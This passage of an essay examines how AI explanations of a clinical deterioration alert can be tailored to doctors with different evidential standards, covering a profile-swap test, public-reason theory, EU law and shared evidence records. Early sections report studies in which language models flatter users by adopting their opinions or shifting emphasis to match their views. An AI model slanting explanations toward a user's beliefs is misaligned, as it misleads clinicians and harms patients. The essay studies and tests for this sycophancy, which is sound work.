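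It also matters whether a response attributes a judgment to the user's standards or presents it as the system's own. When the admirer of positivism asked about the philosopher J. L. Austin, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that a logical positivist would probably be skeptical of Austin's work. That is a claim about what follows from a standard, and it may well be true. When a pragmatist who disliked German idealism asked about Hegel, GPT-5.4 presented the user's opinion as its own fair judgment, saying that a tradition too fond of obscurity had inflated Hegel's reputation. On the ward, a system could properly write that the mechanism is weak evidence by Dr A's standards, but it should not lower the 40% because Dr A is doubtful.

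Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information may not be enough. Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile and memories. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance score only from 0.4 to 21.0 when both were present. A safer design would record Dr A's standards but withhold Dr A's opinion of the patient from the model that writes the explanation.

### The profile-swap check

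A hospital can test whether its system adapts to standards or to conclusions by holding the prediction and the evidence fixed and swapping the user's profile:

1. The hospital fixes the prediction, the attribution scores and a list of the evidence for and against. For the ward patient, the list would include the normal blood pressure and the fact that the mechanism alone supports a risk of only about 18%.
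2. It writes four profiles, which combine each doctor's standards with each of two opinions, that the patient will deteriorate or that the patient will be fine. It also includes a condition with no profile.
3. The system writes several explanations in each condition, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next.
4. Someone who has not seen the profiles records the stated risk, any words that strengthen or weaken it, and which unfavorable findings appear and where.

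| Change to the profile | What may change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's standards | The kind of support, its order and its wording | The stated risk and the unfavorable findings |
| The doctor's opinion of the patient | Nothing | The whole explanation, apart from random variation |

Suppose the system mentions the normal blood pressure in 95% of explanations for doctors who doubt the alert, but in only 60% for doctors who expect the patient to deteriorate. The system fails the check, even if every sentence it wrote was true.

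Wang and colleagues ran a similar test by reversing the preferences in their profiles, and the model's assessment flipped in 94.8% of cases. The questions were about topics such as a philosopher's importance, where a model's answers can vary more than when it has to explain a fixed prediction, so a clinical system might do better. But a clinical system that produced anything like that result would be repeating doctors' opinions back to them.

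The condition without a profile is necessary because two profiles can distort an explanation in the same way. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic responses and tested each with 20 profiles. For 58% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy, so swapping one of those profiles for another would often have failed to reveal it. The hospital should also swap past conversations, since these can affect a model's answers even when the profile is blank.

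If the hospital only compared the explanations with each other, a system could pass by leaving the normal blood pressure out of all of them, so the hospital also has to compare each one with the full list of evidence. It has to allow some differences in how strong the support is, because Dr A's mechanism supports a much lower risk than Dr B's outcome figures do. If the system had to sound equally sure of both, it would have to misstate one of them. The system should give the risk as 40% in both explanations and state how far the support in each goes toward that figure.

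The check also has to cover emphasis. If a finding appears in the first line for one doctor and the last line for another, both explanations include it, but a busy doctor may never reach the last line. Adapting to doctors' standards unavoidably changes the order somewhat, but it is a warning sign if the order changes with a doctor's opinion of the patient.

### When a conclusion has shaped the standard

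The profile-swap check works only if the hospital can describe a doctor's standards separately from the doctor's conclusions. Suppose Dr A began to insist on mechanisms only after several alerts, backed by outcome figures alone, had contradicted Dr A's judgment. The standard now helps Dr A keep believing that such alerts are unreliable. A system could pass the check and still reinforce that belief every time it deferred to the standard.

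How an expert came to hold a standard is not enough to discredit it. Some doctors came to rely on outcome studies after antiarrhythmic drugs failed. They too changed their standards because of a conclusion, but that conclusion was about how well a kind of evidence had worked in earlier cases. They could then apply the new standard both to treatments they liked and to those they doubted.

The hospital could look for the same consistency in Dr A. It could ask Dr A to estimate each patient's risk, then show Dr A alerts backed by equally strong outcome figures and no known mechanism. Some alerts would match Dr A's estimate and others would contradict it. If Dr A gives the figures a likelihood ratio near 1 in both cases, Dr A gives them little weight whatever the alert concludes. If Dr A gives them a ratio of 3 when the alert matches the estimate and 1 when it doesn't, Dr A's demand for a mechanism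 depends on the alert's conclusion.

Schoenfield's definition of standards does not rule out the second pattern, because a function from evidence to belief could include a rule to discount any figures that contradict one's first impression. It would be too strict to require that the weight of evidence never depend on what the doctor already thinks. As Jern and colleagues showed, an ideal Bayesian may reasonably suspect that a surprising test result is wrong. A doctor with good evidence that a patient is stable likewise has some reason to question a figure that implies the opposite. So a difference between the two ratings proves little by itself. The hospital would have to ask whether Dr A's evidence about the patient justifies a difference that large, and reasonable experts may disagree about that.

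When the test is inconclusive, it can help to ask Dr A, before showing the prediction, what evidence would raise or lower Dr A's estimate and by how much. The system could then use those answers to write the explanation. Dr A might still be biased by earlier cases, but could no longer decide what counts as a good reason after seeing the model's prediction.

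## Is it honest and accountable to give different experts different reasons?

Dr A and Dr B have to decide together whether to call the intensive care team for the patient with a 40% risk. Dr A has read that acid is building up in the patient's blood, and Dr B has read that 390 of 1,000 earlier patients with similar scores deteriorated. Both accept the prediction, so they call the team. Half an hour later, a blood test shows that the acidity has returned to normal, while the model's score is still 40%. Dr A wants to cancel the call, but Dr B sees no need to. They then discover that the system gave them different reasons.

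If two doctors get different explanations of the same AI prediction, either could feel misled, even if both explanations are true and each meets its reader's standards. A patient or auditor who asked why the hospital made its decision would also get two answers.

### Shared reasons and separate reasons

Political philosophers have a similar debate about whether a law can be legitimate if citizens accept it for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* starts from the principle that each person must have sufficient reason to endorse a coercive law. Consensus theorists add that people must be able to share those reasons. Convergence theorists, including Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (2010), let each person have their own. For example, utilitarians might accept a law because it increases utility, and Christians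 because it agrees with the Bible.

This debate is about state power, so it applies to the two doctors only by analogy. Some authors have applied public reason to AI. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, uses it to work out what justifications decision-makers owe to people subject to automated decisions. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses the argument that medical AI must be explainable to meet basic standards of legitimacy. Unlike the people Binns considers, though, Dr A and Dr B are making the decision themselves.

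The case for convergence is that we justify laws out of respect for the people who have to obey them, so each person needs a good reason, but they don't all need the same one. The encyclopedia compares this to a trade in which one person wants apples and the other wants bananas. Both gain, and neither needs to know why the other wanted the fruit. On the ward, insisting on a shared reason could leave the doctors unable to agree about a patient who needs help.

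According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, critics of convergence reply that people who accept a law for different reasons may later disagree about how to interpret and apply it. This happened on the ward, where the doctors agreed to call the team but did not agree on what would make the call unnecessary.

A weaker form of consensus allows people to rely on different reasons if each accepts the other's reason as a valid consideration. For example, two citizens who care about both equal opportunity and religious freedom might support the same law, one because it promotes equal opportunity and the other because it protects religious freedom. Many real doctors could meet this condition because they value both mechanisms and statistics, but Dr A and Dr B could not, since neither accepts a prediction based on the kind of support the other relies on.

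Vallier and others distinguish three tests that a person's reason might have to pass. The table applies them to Dr A's mechanism.

| Test | What Dr B would have to grant | Would Dr B grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | The mechanism justifies accepting the prediction for Dr A, by Dr A's own standards | Yes |
| Accessibility | It justifies accepting the prediction for Dr A, by standards that both doctors share | Only if they share a standard for how much a mechanism counts |
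| Shareability | It justifies accepting the prediction for both doctors, by shared standards | No |

Accessibility is the most common requirement in the political debate, but on the ward it depends on the very question that divides the doctors.

The analogy is also weaker for predictions than for decisions. A law may need no justification beyond everyone having good reason to want it, but a patient's risk does not depend on what the doctors have reason to accept. If the tool is badly calibrated for patients like this one, giving each doctor a different reason to believe the 40% figure will not make it accurate. So convergence is easier to defend as a way for the doctors to agree on calling the team than as a way to agree on the risk.

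### Arguing from someone else's standards

Jonathan Quong, a consensus theorist, argues that convergence makes people insincere. Billingham explains the objection in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* with two citizens, Alf and Betty, who support the same law because of rival doctrines. Alf thinks Betty's doctrine is false, so he must think she has no real reason to support the law. If he encourages her to support it anyway, he is taking advantage of what he considers her mistake.

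Billingham replies that people can be justified in believing something false. Aristotle was justified in believing that the sun goes around the earth, given what he knew. Alf can therefore sincerely regard Betty as justified if her reason follows from her own beliefs and values. But Billingham adds that the reason must still hold up once Betty has any relevant information that is easy to get and has corrected any obvious errors.

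A system that adapts to standards could easily fail this condition. The hospital can calculate from its own records that Dr A's mechanism supports a risk of only about 18%. If Dr A accepts the 40% figure only because the system left out this calculation, Billingham's defense does not apply. It would apply if Dr A saw the calculation and gave it little weight, because the acceptance would then reflect Dr A's standards rather than a missing fact.

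In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), John Rawls describes a more open way to argue from another person's beliefs, which he calls "reasoning from conjecture". We start from what we believe are other people's basic doctrines, which we may not hold, and try to show that they can still endorse a reasonable political view. Rawls distinguishes this from public justification, which argues from premises that we accept and think others could reasonably accept too. He requires anyone reasoning from conjecture to be sincere, explain their intentions openly, and state that they do not assert the premises they are arguing from.

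A hospital could meet similar requirements. A language model may have no beliefs to be insincere about, but the hospital decides what its system shows and why. Suppose the hospital bought the tool because of its track record and would not have trusted a mechanism alone. The system could show Dr A this note:

> The hospital relies on this tool because its past predictions were accurate. You prefer explanations that give a mechanism, so here is one. The model used some of the same signs to make its prediction, but it did not use this mechanism. The mechanism alone supports a risk of about 18%. Dr B has seen outcome figures instead, and you can open them here.

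The hospital has to be more committed to what it shows Dr A than Rawls's speaker is to the premises. It must believe that the patient is breathing fast and that acid is building up, but it need not endorse Dr A's view that a mechanism is a good enough reason to accept the prediction. If it makes this clear, it is not being sycophantic, because it does not pretend to agree with Dr A.

Schwartzman, who develops Rawls's idea, considers three objections: that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that the speaker may lack the authority to reason from someone else's doctrine. The third objection is serious on the ward, because a system may have inferred Dr A's standards wrongly. The note should therefore give Dr A a way to correct the standards attributed to her or him.

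Doctors should also be careful not to read goodwill into an explanation that fits the way they think. In politics, some convergence theorists think that arguing in another group's terms helps to build trust because it takes a lot of effort, which is a sign of goodwill. But a language model can write in Dr A's terms, or anyone else's, with almost no effort.

### What moved the model and what supports its prediction

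Even an argument that openly starts from Dr A's standards would be dishonest if it misdescribed how the model reached its prediction. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favor of the action. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease but can't be bothered to see his doctor, so he donates blood, knowing that the service will test it. His wish for a test explains why he donated, but it does not justify putting other people at risk.

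A model has no motives, but a faithful attribution describes what led to its output. The mechanism given to Dr A and the outcome figures given to Dr B are instead meant to support the prediction.

Suppose the model also predicts a 40% risk for a different patient, based on the patient's age and a long list of medications. The system writes, "The model flagged this patient because acid is building up in the blood." Acid is building up, and this is a reason to expect deterioration, but the sentence gives Dr A a false belief about what the model based its prediction on. That belief could lead to two mistakes.

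One is to give the acid too little weight. Doctors find this mechanism twice as often in patients who deteriorate as in those who do not. If the model's inputs carried no information about acid, Dr A should add the mechanism to the prediction:

new odds = (0.40 / 0.60) × 2 ≈ 1.33, which is a probability of about 57%.

If Dr A believes the model has already taken the acid into account, Dr A will stay at 40%. A doctor who calls the intensive care team only above 50% would then fail to call it. For the original patient, the right figure would be closer to 40%, because the model had already used that patient's breathing rate and lactate. Dr A can't tell how much to add without knowing what the model used.

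The other mistake comes later, if a new test shows that the acidity is normal. Dr A may then decide that the alert was wrong, although the model never relied on acidity. The false sentence could also hide a fault in the model. If the medication list is a poor guide to risk, a doctor who thinks the model detected acid has no reason to question the model's use of the list.

Human experts may also give reasons other than the ones that led to their conclusions. *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, by Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, points out that doctors sometimes rely on intuition, and that their explanations may be partly stories constructed afterward to fit valid reasoning. The paper still recommends several targeted explanations for different users over one comprehensive explanation. Such targeting can be honest if the system labels each reason correctly. For example,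 it could write "the model used" before the attribution and "separate evidence suggests" before the mechanism.

### Justifiability in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to show an opaque model's motivating reasons, the ones that led to its prediction, but cannot do so because they only approximate the model after the fact. LIME, for instance, fits a straight line to the model's behavior near one case, and a straight line can't match a curve everywhere. They propose giving up the search for motivating reasons and asking for justifiability instead. They say people can trust a model without understanding it, as long as it is reliable and its use is justifiable.

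Their main analogy is with an appeals court. A judge who reviews a trial decision normally asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound, not what the trial judge was thinking. They also describe a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars, so anyone who understood it would trust it less.

The proposal works best for decisions such as who should receive a kidney. A patient ranked low wants to know whether the ranking was fair, and attribution scores will not settle that. Babic and colleagues accordingly define justifiability as an acceptable ethical justification for how the expected benefits and harms are distributed. Dr A and Dr B, however, want a reason to believe a prediction. The definition in Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), *All you need is…. justification*, fits them better. It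 says an algorithm is justifiable if it can provide understanding of why its decision is correct. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that justifiability serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions better than transparency does.

Under either version, the model's inner workings still matter on the ward. A doctor has to combine the model's output with other evidence, whereas an appeals judge reviews a finished argument. For the patient with the long medication list, the right answer can be 40% or 57%, depending on what the model has already used. So the hospital needs both a justification for relying on the tool and the best available account of what drove each prediction.

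Justifiability partly supports giving the doctors different reasons. Babic and colleagues accept that a decision can have more than one good justification, just as different legal arguments can lead to the same verdict. But they also discuss a hospital that treats the sickest patients first and then, when this produces a racial imbalance, switches to treating the poorest. Even if the final distribution looks balanced, the hospital should disclose and explain the switch. A hospital that justifies a decision to one doctor with a mechanism and to another with statistics is changing its rationale from person to person, and it should make a similar disclosure to them. Babic and colleagues would also object to letting a language model write moral justifications, since they think people should do the moral reasoning themselves.

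The court analogy also raises a problem for tailoring. Both sides in a trial receive the same written opinion. If the judge gave each side a different one, an appeals court would not know which to review.

### Contesting a decision that has two accounts

Colleagues are the first people who might challenge a decision. Tailoring explanations could help them, because Dr A and Dr B together have more evidence than either would have alone. But they will compare what they saw only if they know that it differed. If they don't know, they may also trust their agreement too much, because reaching the same conclusion for different reasons can make their judgments seem independent even though both started from the same AI prediction of 40%.

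Giving doctors different reasons can make a decision harder for patients to challenge. Suppose the hospital has told its doctors to call the intensive care team whenever the risk exceeds 20%. A patient is harmed during a needless transfer and learns that the validation study excluded people with the same condition, so Dr B's figures do not apply. The hospital replies that Dr A had an independent reason, the mechanism. If the patient had challenged the mechanism first, the hospital could have cited the figures instead.

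Relying on a second reason when the first fails is legitimate only if the second is sufficient. Here it is not, because the mechanism supports a risk of only 18%, which is below the threshold. The patient can't show this without seeing both reasons and how strong each is. To avoid falling back on insufficient reasons, the hospital could commit in advance to which grounds would justify a call. An auditor would also need to know what each doctor saw before deciding, which is a reason to keep a shared record.

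Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions that patients might reasonably ask about a diagnosis made with AI, including whether all the evidence points the same way, how good the AI is, and why the doctor followed its advice. Dr A cannot answer the first two from the mechanism alone. Ploug and Holm also argue that some requests for an explanation are really challenges to the AI's conclusion, and that explaining how the AI works may not answer them. A patient who says a neighbor with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis may want someone to check the result.

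They also point out that the explanation method simplifies the model, and the doctor often then simplifies the explanation for the patient. Adapting the explanation to the doctor adds another change between these two steps. A patient who talks to both doctors could get two accounts that seem to contradict each other, and might reasonably conclude that the hospital does not know why it acted.

### What European law requires

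The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the credit agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

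The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step will do. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result, might be enough. The explanation is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. An agency cannot refuse to give one simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side.

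The ruling allows and even encourages adapting the wording, because an explanation that its recipient can't understand does not meet the requirement. It also allows some adaptation of selection, since the court did not prescribe a single form of explanation. However, it restricts adapting standards. A mechanism or a track record might help persuade the customer that a decision was right, but neither could replace an account of how the agency actually used her data.

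The right belongs to the people a decision affects, not to the experts who make it, and it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision by a doctor who seriously considers an alert before acting therefore falls outside the ruling. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A hospital whose doctors almost always followed the model might face a similar argument.

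The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more directly concerned with experts. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A hospital that uses such a system, which the Act calls a "deployer", must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. The Act also requires systems to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on AI. An explanation that made Dr A more likely to accept wrong predictions would work against that aim, even if it suited Dr A's standards.

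The Act also gives people affected by some decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers a list of uses, including credit scoring and emergency triage, so it may not cover an alert on an ordinary ward. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a hospital has to check which duties already apply to it.

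Legal experts are not sure that current explanation methods are good enough for the people these laws protect. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts in law and AI several kinds of explanation of a credit decision and gathered their views through nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged compliance with the GDPR largely by whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied.

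Neither law requires or forbids a hospital to give Dr A a mechanism or Dr B outcome figures. A hospital that adapts its explanations must still make sure that the doctors can interpret the prediction properly. Where a patient has a right to an explanation, the hospital must be able to describe how it actually made the decision, and it can't meet that duty by giving whichever reason convinced each doctor.

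## Can one shared record serve experts with incompatible standards?

Dr A and Dr B found out too late that they had different reasons for calling the intensive care team, because the system had shown each of them only one reason. The hospital could put both reasons in a single record that the doctors, the patient and an auditor can all read. Several proposals work roughly this way, and none requires the doctors to adopt the same standards. Such a record might settle their disagreement or only display it, but either way somebody has to read it and keep it up to date.

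### Several questions, one record

*Explanation for Whom?*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, begins with a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same feature attribution and disagree about whether it explains anything. Faithfulness and similar measures describe how an explanation relates to the model, but reveal little about how it relates to the question somebody is asking. The proposed remedy is "hospitality", rather than a better single explanation or a separate one for each audience. A record is hospitable if it gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions about the same decision and keeps visible where the answers diverge.

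Marking an answer means stating which question it answers. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a language model does something similar by responding to an ambiguous question with several interpretations, each paired with its answer. For example, a model asked "What other state ruled it?" might reply that if "other state" means the predecessor of Bohemia, the answer is Greater Moravia. "Why is this patient's risk 40%?" is similarly ambiguous, because Dr A is asking about the patient's body and Dr B is asking about earlier patients.

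A record for the two doctors might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 40% risk of deterioration within eight hours (average: 10%) |
| What did the model use? | Compared with the average patient: fast breathing (+14 points), raised lactate (+11), age (+7), normal blood pressure (−2) |
| What is happening in this patient's body? | Acid is building up, and the patient is breathing fast to compensate. This is separate evidence, which the model did not use in this form. Alone, it supports a risk of about 18%. |
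| What happened to earlier patients? | Of 1,000 patients with scores near 40%, 390 deteriorated. |
| What counts against the prediction? | Blood pressure is normal. On this ward, fast breathing was half as common among patients who deteriorated as among those who did not. |
| Where do the answers diverge? | If the acidity returns to normal, the mechanism no longer supports the prediction. The outcome figures still do, unless the score changes. |
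| Why does the hospital use this tool? | It predicted accurately in tests on this ward. All figures assume that patients get their usual care. Next audit: March. |

If the doctors had read this before calling the team, they would have known that a normal acidity result would remove Dr A's reason but not Dr B's. They could have decided in advance whether such a result would cancel the call. They would still disagree about whether it should, and the record only shows that disagreement, but it does so half an hour earlier, when they can still plan for it.

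The shared record would end some disagreements. If Dr A had accepted the 40% only because nobody mentioned that the mechanism supports 18%, the record would correct the omission. It would also correct any assumption by Dr B that the tool's good track record meant nothing counted against this prediction.

The obvious drawback is length. This record has seven entries, whereas the clinicians who tested the prototype warning system saw three contributing factors. A doctor who gets 20 alerts in a shift would need 20 minutes to spend a minute on each record, and a doctor without that time will read only the top two lines. The hospital also has to decide which questions are legitimate. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* allows for at most five interpretations, and suggests that with more it may be better to ask the user what they meant. A ward with ten kinds of doctor would quickly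 reach that limit.

### Different views of the same evidence

The hospital can shorten what each doctor reads without going back to private reasons. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes a design pattern called shared evidence with audience-specific views. A common store holds the claims, evidence, assumptions and disagreements. Each audience gets its own view, which must state what it has simplified and link to the material behind it. Dr A's view could start with the mechanism and Dr B's with the outcome figures, and each doctor could also read the other's view.

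XstrAI's evidence card also fixes the facts before a language model writes for different readers, but the pattern goes further by tracking later changes. If a claim changes, the system identifies every view that depends on it, and a named person reviews them. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined material for storing energy. Two theories of why it degrades fit the data. Scientists want an observation that would distinguish between them, while operators only need to know the safe limits. When a new observation challenges one of the claims, a scientific lead reviews the theory and an operating lead checks whether the limits still hold. In the ward example, the normal acidity result would trigger a review of Dr A's view, and Dr B would be notified that Dr A's reason no longer held.

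That takes staff time, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a single view may be enough when readers have similar needs. They also warn that a shared account can come to be treated as the authorized interpretation, so people who want to challenge it may need an independent account. Privacy rules may keep some readers from seeing the underlying evidence. Zhu and colleagues used two hypothetical cases and judged the designs themselves, so nobody yet knows whether the pattern improves understanding. The commercial products they cite, such as Google's NotebookLM, show only that software can produce different accounts from the same sources.

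They do suggest a useful test. In their second case, where a community chooses between energy projects, they would ask each participant to describe fairly a reason for the choice that participant opposes. A hospital could ask Dr A to explain why Dr B accepts the prediction and what would change Dr B's mind. If Dr A can't, the shared record has probably become two linked records, each used by only one doctor.

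### Cooperation without agreement

In 1989, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer published a sociological history of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. The museum's scientists depended on amateur naturalists and trappers who had little interest in their theories. Star and Griesemer argued that these groups could cooperate despite seeing things differently because they shared "boundary objects", which were flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognize as the same thing.

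Maps of California were one example. The amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state. Standard forms were another example. A collector who filled in where and when an animal had been caught gave the biologists usable data without having to care what they would do with it.

In the sample record, the patient, time, prediction and attribution could form an outline that both doctors would recognize as the same. Dr A would fill it in with physiology and Dr B with statistics. The outline has to stay the same for both, because if the system gave Dr A a risk of 18% and Dr B a risk of 40%, they would no longer be using the same record.

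The museum's contributors, however, seldom had to make a decision together. A trapper could deliver a specimen and leave, whereas Dr A and Dr B must decide together whether to call the team. A boundary object lets people cooperate despite disagreeing, and it works best when they don't have to settle the disagreement right away. The doctors can use the record to hand over a patient or plan the next blood test, but when their standards lead to opposite decisions, the hospital also needs a rule for who decides.

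### What the hospital can tell everybody

The last entry in the sample record describes the hospital and its tool, not the patient. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think such information should come first. They argue that attributions and accuracy scores give a doctor little reason to rely on a system unless the doctor already has grounds to trust the people who built and deployed it. They compare accuracy scores to a surgical consent form, which reassures patients only because those patients trust the institution of medicine.

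Their alternative is to give every professional an institutional explanation, which covers the designers' goals, how clinicians took part, what the tests measured, which patients the system suits, and when someone will check it again. For instance, a model for detecting melanoma should come with the information that its training images showed mostly light-skinned people and that it is probably less reliable on darker skin.

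Theunissen and Browning apply this to the model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. They agree with Alex London that its predictions were accurate, given the aggressive care asthma patients received, but the doctors thought it was predicting what would happen if everyone got the same care. A feature attribution would have listed asthma as protective and left them just as puzzled. A statement that every prediction assumes the patient's usual care would have cleared up the confusion and warned them not to use a low score as a reason to withhold that care.

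If nobody has treated the ward patient yet, a similar statement could settle the doctors' dispute over fast breathing by reminding Dr B that the ward's unfavorable figures come from patients whom nurses treated early. Both doctors would read the same sentence, and neither would have to change standards.

Audits matter because a true institutional explanation can go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors had little else to go on. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, and they think continuing without a test was no longer defensible. Laboratory results can also mislead from the start. A Google system for detecting diabetic eye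 disease was about 90% accurate on clear, well-lit images but often could not read images taken in clinics.

This requires continuing work by engineers and clinicians on site, and the result contains nothing about the individual patient, so the wording would be the same for a patient with a 40% risk and one with a 4% risk. It also suits Dr B much better than Dr A, because tests and audits are outcome evidence. Dr A might come to trust the hospital completely and still want to know what is happening in the patient's body.

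### Evidence for and against

The entries so far do little to stop both doctors from accepting a wrong prediction for their separate reasons. The record's list of evidence against the prediction is meant to help with that. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes building the whole system around such evidence. Miller describes two imaginary friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI is designed like Bluster, though only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster at a talk Miller gave.

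Miller proposes evaluative AI, in which the system need not recommend anything. In one example, a doctor must choose among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. The system highlights the three most likely, and the doctor picks one to examine. The lesion's color, scarring and position on the back are evidence for basal cell carcinoma, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness are evidence against it. The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

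Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three price levels. Participants also gave a probability for each price level. The researchers scored these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower scores are better.

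| What participants saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| Its evidence only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

The evaluative group agreed with the model less often, but more selectively. Its members agreed with right predictions 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw a recommendation, and they took no longer. They were not protected from misleading evidence, though. In a smaller follow-up in which people explained their choices, all the evidence about one house favored a medium price, and everyone in the evaluative group chose medium when the right answer was high.

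*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a much less encouraging result. 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The evaluative group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no AI and 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's probability, though the differences between groups were not significant. The evaluative group also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than the other two, and only 63% of the group opened the evidence in every round.

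The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. Le and colleagues displayed some of the evidence by default and had no group working without AI. In Kornowicz's study, the AI was barely better than unaided participants, so there was little to gain from using it. Miller anticipated that people might ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and recommended the approach for infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. Alerts about the next eight hours, on a ward that gets many of them, do not obviously fit that description.

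Evaluative AI also has trouble with rival standards, because somebody has to decide which column a finding belongs in. Le and colleagues measure the weight of a piece of evidence as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive for evidence in favor of a hypothesis and negative for evidence against it. They let a decision-maker multiply each weight by its importance. A dermatologist could give dense hair in a skin image an importance of zero, and Dr A could do the same with a recent discharge from hospital. But one doctor's likelihood ratio for fast breathing is 3 and the other's is 1/2, so their weights have opposite signs. Multiplying by a positive number can't change a weight's sign, so fast breathing would have to appear in both columns, with a note in each saying which doctor's standards were used.

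### A second model that disagrees

A second model that disagrees with the first can also supply the opposing case. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) defines a dissenting explanation as an explanation of a different prediction by a second model. The study tested this with 178 people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 20 reviews with the help of an AI that was right about 12 of them. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and a second also saw the words that supported it. A third group saw the same information as the second, plus another model's opposing prediction and the words that supported that. The fourth group saw the first model's words for and against its prediction.

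Participants who saw the dissent agreed with wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw a single explanation, and less often than those who saw one model's evidence on both sides. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Reingold and colleagues present this as less over-reliance at no cost in accuracy, but there is a less flattering reading. Each review was either real or fake, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction got the right answer. If the dissent had led people to reject another 15% of the wrong predictions and had changed nothing else, their accuracy would have risen by 6 percentage points. For accuracy to stay level, they must also have rejected another 10% of the right ones. (The study could have missed a small gain.)

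The dissent may simply have led participants to set the AI aside and trust their own judgment. Another group of 45 people, who had no AI, supports this reading. They were right 61% of the time, about as often as everyone else, and their answers matched the model's about as closely as those of the people who saw the dissent. Setting the AI aside is harmless when it is right only 60% of the time, but on a ward with a much better model it would lead to deaths.

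Dissent can also create a false balance. The researchers chose only reviews on which the models disagreed, so the dissenting model was wrong about the 12 reviews that the first model got right. They also found ways to produce a dissenting model on demand, such as adding the review, with the opposite label, to a small training set. With 320 training examples, this worked for 91% of reviews, and the resulting models were still 84% accurate overall. A hospital could therefore attach a respectable-looking dissent to almost any prediction. If its main model were right about 90% of yes-or-no predictions, dissents produced on demand would be wrong 90% of the time, and the record would have to state this beside each dissent.

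More recent experiments also give reason for caution. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points, not a significant gain, when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that combined several types of input and was right 75% of the time. Between the two extremes, each 10-point increase in how often people followed right advice came with an 8.8-point drop in how often they overrode wrong advice. Accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right, but people were mostly just agreeing with it more. Srinivasan and Thomason got better results when they gave doctors counter-explanations only when trust was high. This suggests that a shared record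 might keep the opposing case available to everyone but vary how prominently it appears.

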